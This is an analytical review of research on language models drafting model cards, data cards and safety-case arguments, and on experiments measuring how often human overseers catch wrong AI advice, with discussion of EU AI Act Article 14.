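Giving Qwen3-30B-A3B all three sources instead of the paper alone changed the average ratings from two human annotators by only about 0.02 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to find scattered information in long documents. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it directly, because they report quality ratings for it and not the share of fields filled.

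Completeness also varied by subject. The average across the ten models was above 0.7 for fields such as model details and performance, and below 0.5 for ethical considerations and maintenance.

The finding about ethical considerations matters most for safety documents. Three small models independently drafted the reference cards, and their drafts on ethical considerations were unusually similar, averaging 0.848 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sources containing little about ethics, which led all three models to produce much the same placeholder text. A provider that treated agreement among the models as confirmation would therefore be most confident in the fields with the least evidence.

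The reference cards also call for some caution because language models wrote them. Editing improved their ratings from two doctoral students, from an average of 3.3 out of 5 for unedited drafts to about 4.1. But the students' ratings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44), and the scores from one of the three judging models were almost uncorrelated with the first student's.

Two of the tested models had also helped make the reference cards. Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the passages for them, which may have given it an advantage in matching their fields. GPT-OSS-20B edited some of them but still finished near the bottom.

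### Rearranging an existing card

Rearranging a human-written card should be easier for a language model than writing a new one, because the content already exists. In August 2026, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer tested this in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* with a tool called MCTidy, which uses Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move a card's text into a standard template, with instructions to add nothing.

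The study used 48 popular models whose cards had at least 1,000 words of description. The researchers made a checklist of the individual statements in each original card, typically 69, and one author compared the rearranged card with the checklist by hand. Checking by hand is slow, but the results are more trustworthy than scores from another language model.

The typical card kept 93.8% of its statements, and the worst kept 47.9%. Despite the instructions, 147 subsections contained something that the original card did not support. Toma and colleagues report this as 10.2% of 1,440 subsections, but their table lists 32 subsections for each of 48 cards, or 1,536 in total, which would make the rate 9.6%. About a third of the subsections were empty, so the rate among those with text was probably around 13% or 14%.

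The errors varied widely by subsection. The subsections on intended users and ethical considerations each had unsupported content in 15 of the 48 cards (31.2%), while the citation details had none.

The model tended to extend the list of intended users, adding researchers, developers, businesses and educators when the original card named only some of these groups, or none. In the section on ethical considerations, the most common fault was copying the template's description of what the section should contain. This happened in ten cards, and an attentive reader would probably notice it. The fault in the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat would be harder to notice, because the model added broad statements about safety practices that the original card never mentioned. The model also invented reasons why developers had chosen their training or test data.

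Toma and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the additions were mostly vague and easy to correct. That may be fair for someone browsing Hugging Face, but in the file for a hiring tool, the intended users help define what the provider has to test. A regulator would also want to rely on the file's statements about safety practices, including any that the language model invented.

Running MCTidy three times gave very similar cards. This shows that the tool is stable, but not that its cards are accurate, because a model can repeat an error, such as adding "educators" to every list, in each run.

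### A jury that saw only the cited files

The same researchers built a second tool, MCGenie, which writes a card from scratch. They removed the existing cards from the 48 repositories and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, along with the paper if there was one. The model had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" when the files didn't contain the answer to a question.

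A jury of language models then judged each subsection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the first two verdicts, and GPT-5 decided when they disagreed. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, or 54.17%. The other 22 had one to three faulty subsections each, averaging 1.41.

At that average, about 31 of the 1,536 subsections would be faulty, or 2%. A developer who looks up one fact will therefore probably find it correct, but a reviewer who must approve the whole card has close to an even chance of approving at least one error.

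About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or training setting. Another 23% were inferences that the source didn't support. In one card, MCGenie inferred a model's language specialism from the model's name. The remaining 17% involved citations that the jury could not confirm. Half of these arose only because the researchers had removed or shortened some files before the jury saw them, so a few of the reported errors may not be errors.

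The choice of files given to the jury could also hide errors. The researchers first gave the jury all the files for each model, but some requests were too long, so they switched to the files that each card cited. For example, the card for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, states that the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels and cites the Whisper paper. The configuration file for this version gives 128. The jury caught the discrepancy, but if it had seen only the paper, it would have had no reason to reject the number.

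A card can therefore pass without anyone comparing it with the files it doesn't cite. In a provider's records, one of those files could be a later test report with worse results.

The jury also judged what the cards contained, so it had little reason to object to omissions or to entries that said only "Insufficient information". About a third of the generated subsections were empty. Twelve generated cards left the caveats subsection empty, compared with 3 of the human originals. Seventeen listed no training datasets, compared with 3 originals, and 25 listed no licence, compared with 14. The generated cards did better than the originals on some subjects, including how developers had prepared the training data.

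Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and judged them, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. Toma and colleagues did not check the verdicts by hand, because that would have required expert knowledge of dozens of models. The 54.17% figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

### Why a similarity of 0.9 doesn't show accuracy

Toma and colleagues also report that the generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the human ones. To measure this, software converts each card into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two:

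similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1. Two texts about the same subject in similar language usually have similar vectors, even when they disagree on a detail that matters. For example, "the tool passed the age test" and "the tool failed the age test" report opposite results but share a subject and nearly all their words.

A further experiment by the same researchers shows that a card can lose most of its evidence and still get a high similarity score. For the 26 models that had a paper, they generated the cards again without it. All 26 new cards lacked citation details, and 23 had nothing in the main subsection for test results. The new cards' typical similarity to the earlier generated cards was still 0.91.

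Empty subsections also raise the similarity scores, because two blanks match almost perfectly. Decision thresholds, which most cards left empty, were among the subsections with the highest similarity. Caveats and recommendations were among the lowest, at roughly 0.76 to 0.80. Toma and colleagues don't report how similar the cards of two unrelated models would be, so readers have no baseline for judging whether 0.9 is high.

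Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Mistral Small 24B's data cards had the highest overlap with the reference cards but one of the lowest quality ratings, because the model tended to copy text without selecting what mattered.

### Older models and newer checks

Every model that wrote cards in these tests is older than the best models available in December 2026. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations behind. The commercial models in MetaGAI were small, cheap versions even when new. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the MCGenie cards, was a leading model in 2025.

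Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes when copying numbers and find more of the relevant passages. It is less clear how much they would improve the fields on ethics and intended users, because the sources often don't cover those topics. A better model could still help by leaving those fields blank more often.

Newer pipelines also check their own output. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg et al., 2025) describes an IBM system that documents benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. After a language model writes the card, the system splits it into single statements, retrieves evidence for each one and scores it from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the evidence supports the statement, a score near 0 means the evidence contradicts it, and a score around 0.5 means the evidence is inconclusive. Low-scoring statements go to a person or back to a language model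 for correction.

Separating contradicted statements from unsupported ones is useful because the two need different corrections. But Hofmann and colleagues report no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how many errors the check catches. They also describe an error it would miss. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only "Portuguese" as the language would pass because the source mentions Portuguese.

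### How good are the human-written cards?

Existing model cards don't set a high standard of completeness for language models to beat. Of the 500 most downloaded models, 498 have a card, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), but the quality of these cards varies widely.

Developers tend to document the technical side and neglect the risks. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Many also mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but rarely in depth.

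In larger samples, most cards don't mention risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found risk content in only 14% of 450,000 cards. It also cites *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an earlier study of about 32,000 cards, in which 17% had a section on risks and limitations, rising to 39% among the 100 most downloaded. Popular models also did better in a small sample in *Learning From the Best* (2026), where 12 of 18 popular cards had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

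Information about training data is often missing too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models that found training datasets disclosed for 14% of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found dataset information for 39% of 97,940 models. It covered only models with more than 100 downloads, which may explain some of the difference.

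Erfan and colleagues used software to turn each model's public information into a structured record. Their results also show that a filled field can be misleading. The description field had text in 99.99% of the records, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had more than a placeholder. Some of these gaps may come from the software. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because many popular cards contain one.

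The main problem with model and data cards written by developers tends to be missing information, but language models tend to fill in more of the template, including parts for which they have no evidence.

People also write generic text. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the cards that mentioned risks had copied the passage word for word from a set of 2,672 cards. A copied warning has much the same weakness as a generated one, since nobody may have checked whether it applies to the model.

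Rao and colleagues built a tool that generates a more specific risk report, and they asked 50 developers to use it in a scenario about choosing a model for hiring. The generated report was preferred to an ordinary model card by 74% of the developers. This preference shows that they found the report useful but doesn't measure its accuracy. The tool draws its risks from other models' cards and from 649 past incidents, so a provider would still have to test whether each risk applies to its own hiring system.

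## Can a language model write a sound safety argument about risk controls?

A language model can turn a template into a well-formed safety argument and suggest weaknesses that engineers have missed. It is much less clear whether its arguments are sound. Most experiments so far have measured how closely the output resembled something people had already written, which is a poor test of whether a system's risk controls work.

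A safety case is harder to write than a model card because it has to give reasons to believe the controls keep the risk acceptably low.

### A drone and its battery

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses part of a safety case for a small drone. The claim and the defeater in this table come from the paper's example, and the details in the other rows are made up.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
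| Hazard | The drone runs out of power and falls on someone |
| Risk control | Software blocks take-off unless the battery holds enough charge for the flight plus a reserve |
| Claim | The drone has enough charge to complete its mission |
| Evidence | A report on 200 test flights, all of which ended with charge to spare |
| Defeater | The battery monitor may be inaccurate |

The hazard is why the control exists, the claim is a statement of what the control should achieve, and the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. For example, if a drone's battery monitor shows 60% when the battery holds 40%, software that works as designed may still let the drone take off without enough charge.

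This objection still stands if every drone in the 200 flights had a new monitor. The engineers could test worn monitors, or add a second control that doesn't depend on the monitor. If they do neither, they should record the defeater as a remaining risk.

Real safety cases are much larger. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents.

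### Filling in a template

Partly because of that length, engineers often start from a pattern, which is a template argument with blanks for details such as the system and its hazards. Odu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in the blanks. They rewrote each pattern as a list of short logical statements about, for example, which claims support which, and asked the models to produce a full case from it.

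The researchers used four test systems and eight combinations of background information. Each model wrote each case five times, for a total of 320. They then compared these with published cases that people had written from the same patterns. The human cases had 24 to 27 elements, where an element is a single claim, step of reasoning, piece of evidence or note on context.

These are GPT-4o's typical similarity scores, on the same cosine measure that Toma and colleagues used for model cards:

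| System | Short request only | With pattern and worked example | With facts about the system as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The high score in the first row mostly shows that GPT-4o copied the pattern correctly. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on the collision-avoidance system without any facts about that system, and adding the facts barely raised the score, probably because the pattern already contained most of the human case's wording. The researchers had completed part of that case by replacing the word "System" with the product's name.

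For the infusion pump, the facts roughly doubled the score. But the researchers took those facts from published descriptions of the pump and its safety case, so people had already done the analysis.

The models also produced arguments of different lengths. For the underwater vehicle, the human case had 24 elements, GPT-4 Turbo's had 18 and GPT-4o's had 42. The pattern called for "one or more" of a certain sub-claim. The human case included three, GPT-4 Turbo's included one and GPT-4o's included three. GPT-4o also completed two that the human authors had deliberately left unfinished. That could be more worrying than an omission, because a reviewer can see from an unfinished branch that work remains.

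Two of the researchers rated the 40 cases from the best-performing set-up on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable". GPT-4o did worst, at 3.5, on the infusion pump, where an error could lead to an overdose. "Reasonable" meant that an element could plausibly have belonged in the human-written case, so an invented test report might be rated reasonable. Odu and colleagues conclude that experts should treat the output as a first draft.

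### The Baidu Apollo study

Three members of the same team, Odu, Belle and Wang, then tried a safety case that wasn't already in the literature. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* covers the part of Baidu's open-source self-driving software that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They first wrote the safety case by hand from public code and papers. It had 38 elements, including 15 claims and 5 pieces of evidence.

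The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write the case five times. Its average similarity to the human-written case was 0.82 when the prompt included a pattern, a worked example and detailed background, but 0.21 when the prompt was only a short request.

This is a better test in one respect, because GPT-4o can hardly have memorised a case that the researchers had only just written. But the background included material they had produced while writing their own version. The model was arranging the results of their analysis, and its low score without that material suggests it depended heavily on their work.

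The study's question is whether a model can outperform human experts, but a similarity score can't measure that. The score is highest when the output is identical to the human-written case, so any improvement on that case would lower it. Nobody rated the generated cases, and Apollo's developers hadn't reviewed the human-written one.

The human case had its own problems, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce them too. One requirement behind it sets an average prediction error of one millimetre, which no forecast of where a pedestrian will walk could plausibly meet. Another part assumes that all obstacles "act independently", although drivers and pedestrians react to each other. The researchers also assumed that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour in use. Two of them reviewed the draft and gave it nearly the best possible marks on criteria such as clarity and good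 form.

### Links and wording

An argument depends on how its parts connect, which a comparison of wording doesn't capture. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared the links in assurance cases that GPT-4o had generated for two earlier studies with the links in human-written cases. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of generated links that are right with the share of human links that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. The cases that GPT-4o had written from patterns scored 0.50, and those from the other study scored 0.18.

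Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models reproduce the content of a safety case more reliably than its structure. That may be true, but two problems with their method weaken the evidence. The original datasets didn't include links for the generated cases, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them, and some of the errors may come from that step. Their content measure also pairs elements without requiring any minimum similarity, so a generated case can score well just by having enough elements.

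Small changes in wording can also alter what a claim covers. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, had Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form. In 36 of them (13%), the translation changed or lost part of the meaning. For example, a claim about "internal and external" abnormal conditions lost those words, so a reader could no longer tell whether it covered a fault inside the system as well as bad weather. Translating the claims back into English exposed many of these losses, but this check would miss a case where the first translation was wrong and the second repeated the mistake.

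### Asking for objections instead

Finding defeaters may suit a language model better than writing the argument, because engineers can simply reject a bad suggestion.

Gohar and Lutz asked GPT-3.5 for defeaters to one claim at a time, without describing the system. The claims came from two safety cases: the drone battery, with 20 known defeaters, and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 103. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in each case and partly matched more than a third. It missed only 17 of the 123.

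Many of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed were doubts about an assumption hidden in the claim. One claim about the collider relied on detecting a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might cause a false reading, but GPT-3.5 didn't generate this defeater. This is a serious weakness, because hidden assumptions are also what a design team is most likely to overlook.

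GPT-3.5 suggested five plausible defeaters for the drone that the human analysts hadn't listed. In one, the drone uses up its battery dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also made far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many of these it made, so it is hard to judge how much sorting an engineer would have to do.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes 171 defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, that a language model generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for a particle collider. About 52% gave specific information on what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair. When eight practitioners used the tool on their own cases, they added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of defeaters came only from people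 and about 30% only from the model.

Viger argues that errors are less dangerous when a model generates defeaters, because an invented defeater creates false doubt, while an invented argument creates false confidence. This is a good reason to prefer the technique, at least when each suggestion is considered alone. But a provider could present a long list of generated defeaters as proof of a thorough search, and the list would then create false confidence.

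One way to estimate what a search has missed comes from ecology, where researchers count fish by catching, tagging and releasing some and then seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Bloomfield tried this with defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini. The formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

The models found about 40 defeaters, and the estimated total was about 70. Bloomfield warns that the estimate isn't meaningful in itself. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the models probably learned from much of the same text, which would make their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

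### What counts as a good defeater

These results depend on people being able to recognise a good defeater, and people often disagree about which defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) revisited the ratings from the project that Viger describes. GPT-4 had written the defeaters, and two reviewers had scored each one from 0 to 2 on how it explained what was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered.

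They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the reviewers agreed and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers agreed on why the cruise-control defeaters mattered for 42 of 75, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.44, for agreement on where the problem lay in the cruise-control case.

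Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to do the rating and report that it improved agreement by about 40%. That figure overstates the gain, because they measured it on a set made up mostly of defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, where agreement was bound to start low. The classifier's agreement with each reviewer on what was wrong and why ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. It also gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, compared with 102 for one reviewer and 125 for the other, so it wouldn't help an engineer sort through a long list of defeaters.

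Better records might help more. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for each defeater, or objection to the safety argument. The form records who or what suggested the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. A reviewer could then see which objections the provider had rejected and judge its reasons. The researchers have applied the form to two systems but haven't yet tested it with users.

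### The NASA survey

The strongest criticism of this research comes from Graydon and Lehman (2025) at NASA's Langley Research Center. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they looked for evidence that language models are fit for these tasks. They found 14 relevant works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven covered writing arguments, six covered defeaters and four covered translating arguments into formal logic, with some overlap.

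Only eight works described any test of whether the method was effective. Four works asked models questions about the notation, such as how many kinds of element a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and a model can know them without being able to judge whether a brake is safe.

Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that these examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been repeating text from their training data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what aviation standards require. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has yet shown that a language model can handle a complete safety argument in any field. They consider such tools experimental and far from the tool qualification that would let engineers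 rely on the output without checking it.

They also question what a list of defeaters adds. Many published examples are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should find. The five new defeaters for the drone battery fit this description because most are events that drain the battery or lengthen the flight. These defeaters are useful if the team's hazard analysis was poor, but they don't show that the model can find a flaw in the reasoning.

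Graydon and Lehman's broader objection is that writing a safety argument is supposed to make engineers think about their design, and "the thinking is the hard part". An engineer who has to justify the drone's battery claim must ask how the software gets the charge level, which leads them to examine the monitor and perhaps change the design. Someone who approves a finished paragraph may never ask that question. Automation could therefore save little more than typing, while making the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip.

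This objection matters more than the one about training data because a better language model wouldn't remove it. If anything, more convincing text would make it easier to skip the thinking. But the objection is still a prediction. Graydon and Lehman acknowledge that researchers don't know how well people supervise generated arguments, and they call for experiments to find out.

### What has changed since

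Some of the replies to the survey are fair, since people do write poor safety cases, as the Apollo example shows. Gohar and Lutz also cite the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft as an example of confirmation bias, where people focus on proving a claim instead of looking for ways it could be wrong. A tool that lists objections could help counter this bias, and the practitioners in Viger's account found it especially useful for checking their own first attempt.

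Bloomfield distinguishes between struggle that merely slows people down and struggle through which they come to understand the system. Ideally, automation would remove the first kind and keep the second. In his own trial, discussing defeaters with the models helped his understanding. They identified the general type of the defeater he considered most important, but missed the defeater itself. He also warns that using the models can replace actual thinking and is "somewhat addictive".

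The main experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models would probably follow a pattern's structure more reliably and flag more hidden assumptions, but these experiments can't show by how much.

Two of the studies go some way towards meeting the survey's objections:

| Objection | Closest answer | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model may have seen the example in training | Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a new case | Review by the system's developers, and human ratings of the output |
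| The examples are too small | The project Viger describes used cases with 317 and 506 elements | The model worked on nine fragments, not whole cases |
| Nobody has studied people working with the model | Eight practitioners used Viger's tool | A measure of whether their finished cases were sounder |

The project Viger describes began before the survey, so it isn't really a reply. None of these experiments made the comparison that Graydon and Lehman consider fair. That comparison would give some engineers a language model and others a good checklist of common defeaters. If the checklist worked as well, there would be little reason to accept the model's errors.

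A convincing test would use a full-size case that no model had seen, plant known flaws in the design, and measure how many of them engineers found with and without a model's help. It would also have to check how well the engineers understood their own system afterwards.

### Does the control exist, and does it work?

Even a well-reasoned safety argument depends on the quality of its evidence. In the format Odu and colleagues gave the models, a piece of evidence consists of an identifier and a description. A language model can write both when no test report exists, and the finished diagram will still look complete. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues make the general point in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* that labelling something as evidence doesn't give it special status.

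A language model can also base its argument on a control that doesn't exist. Viger gives the example of an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, because infrared sensors let the system work in the dark, but the car has no infrared sensors. The reasoning would be fine for a car that had them, so a reviewer who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong.

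The provider of a CV-ranking tool might claim to remove applicants' names before scoring to reduce discrimination. A generated argument can include the reason this should help, what the provider needs to prove, and a good objection, such as that a women's football team listed under hobbies would still reveal an applicant's sex.

A language model can't show that the released version of the tool removes names from CVs. To check that, a reviewer needs a test record from that version that includes the text passed to the scoring model. The language model also can't show that removing names makes any difference. That would take a comparison of the tool's rankings with and without names, and another using CVs that differ only in clues such as the football team. If the provider hasn't run those tests, the evidence boxes in the argument should be empty.

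## Can a document show that human oversight works?

Human oversight is a risk control, so a provider that relies on it needs evidence that it works. A document can explain how people should oversee a system, and logs can record much of what they did, but neither shows how many errors they catch. The most direct way to measure this is to add known errors to the outputs they review and count how many they notice.

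### The rule, the log and the result

A document can describe how human oversight was designed, what oversight took place, or how well it caught errors. This invented example shows how these differ for a tool that recommends which job applicants to reject.

| What the file describes | Example | Can software record it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed oversight | Managers must read every application before rejecting it | It can store the rule and each manager's permissions |
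| Oversight that took place | Managers opened 40 of 300 rejected applications | Yes, including times and overrides, but not attention |
| Errors caught | Managers reversed 3 of 20 wrong rejections | Only if someone supplies the right answers |

Logs can show a lot about how people behave. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used them to study 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients. The professionals used the drafts only 19.4% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they picked the right ones.

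The way human oversight works in practice can differ a lot from its design. UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. *Meaningful human involvement* reports what the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found when it looked at automated recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Most thought their tools only supported decisions that people made, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making those decisions.

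In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool scores applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A file that quoted the training material would describe the design accurately but mislead readers about how the manager actually reviews applicants. The employer's log would also show that a person had clicked "reject" each time.

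Before sale, the provider can describe only the design and perhaps a trial with test users, because its customers' staff haven't started work.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting the design of human oversight, including who the overseers are, what they can stop, how often they monitor the system and whom they alert. Filling it in can improve the design. When the researchers did so for a hiring system, they noticed that each of two overseers might leave responsibility to the other. The template also has a place for measurable results, such as lower error rates, but someone still has to measure them.

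### Fifty overrides in 10,000 decisions

The override rate is an obvious number to put in a file because software can count overrides automatically. But readers can learn little from it, as another invented example shows. Two teams each oversee 10,000 automated decisions, and each overrides 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions by the system | 50 | 500 |
| Errors the team catches | 50 | 50 |
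| Wrong decisions that stand | 0 | 450 |
| Overrides in the log | 50 | 50 |
| Inserted errors caught, out of 100 | about 100 | about 10 |

Team A catches every error and Team B misses nine out of ten, but their logs have the same totals. A report generated from those totals would therefore be the same for both teams, and could include the true statement that reviewers overrode 0.5% of decisions.

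In general,

overrides = (catch rate × wrong decisions) + (false-alarm rate × right decisions)

The log supplies only the number on the left side of the equation. Even if we assume there are no false alarms, we can't work out both the catch rate and the number of wrong decisions from that one number.

Now suppose someone inserts 100 cases with known errors, and Team A catches about 100 of them while Team B catches about 10. Dividing each team's 50 overrides by its catch rate gives an estimate of 50 real errors for Team A and 500 for Team B. Team B's estimate is rough because catching 10 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 18%, so the number of real errors could be between about 280 and 1,000.

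The calculation also assumes that all 50 overrides were right. A third team could produce the same log by reversing 50 correct decisions and catching no errors. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 inserted errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. The simplest way to do this is to include cases known to be correct.

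An experiment by the European Commission's research centre found a similar problem with real people. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

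Participants followed both models equally often, in 55% of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference abstract, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the second model might lead them to discriminate. A regulator who saw only the override rates therefore couldn't have told which model was discriminatory. Participants weren't following the advice blindly, since a coin toss would match it about half the time. But some overrode the fair model in favour of their own prejudices, so an override can add discrimination as well as remove it.

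### How often people notice wrong advice

Several recent experiments have inserted errors into automated advice. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports one in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, and one of these mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

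The doctors missed most of the errors, yet afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. A provider could still put those survey results in its safety documentation as evidence of effective oversight.

AI errors still misled trained doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The effect was probably larger in the three altered cases, since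 these scores average over all six. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

The largest effect comes from a mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

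| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly with right advice | With wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the advice was wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is much lower than the mammogram results, but the figures aren't comparable because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. The experts changed their judgement to match the AI's 67 times in all, and more than half of those changes made the answer worse. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned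 a correct answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at the US military academy at West Point and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem when the system fails to raise an alarm, which overseers often have to do.

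Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The person checking a note may remember the appointment, while someone reviewing a credit score usually has nothing independent to compare it with.

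There is no general catch rate that a provider could cite in its own documentation, because results depend on the task, the kind of error and even the screen layout. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system, and they corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. A provider that asks for a written reason with every override to improve its records could therefore weaken oversight.

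Most of this evidence also comes from artificial tasks, a limitation that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes across the field. In the two medical tests and the mammogram study (after its ten trust-building scans), between 22% and 50% of the advice contained errors. A deployed system may be wrong far less often, but the researchers who tested the portal messages think that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. If so, reviewers of newer and better models might miss an even larger share of the remaining errors.

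### Is awareness enough for Article 14?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty to put a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They argue that this requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the measures worked.

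This is an interpretation, and they know of no other duty in EU law to make people aware of a cognitive bias that could serve as a comparison. It still seems the better reading, because wrong advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had received far more than a notice.

The Act also gives the provider the explicit duty concerning automation bias, even though the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen and the instructions but not the staff's workload, training or working conditions, which are up to the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article doesn't mention.

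Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision can't show that a person relied too much on the system, because anyone can make a mistake. Re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of decisions.

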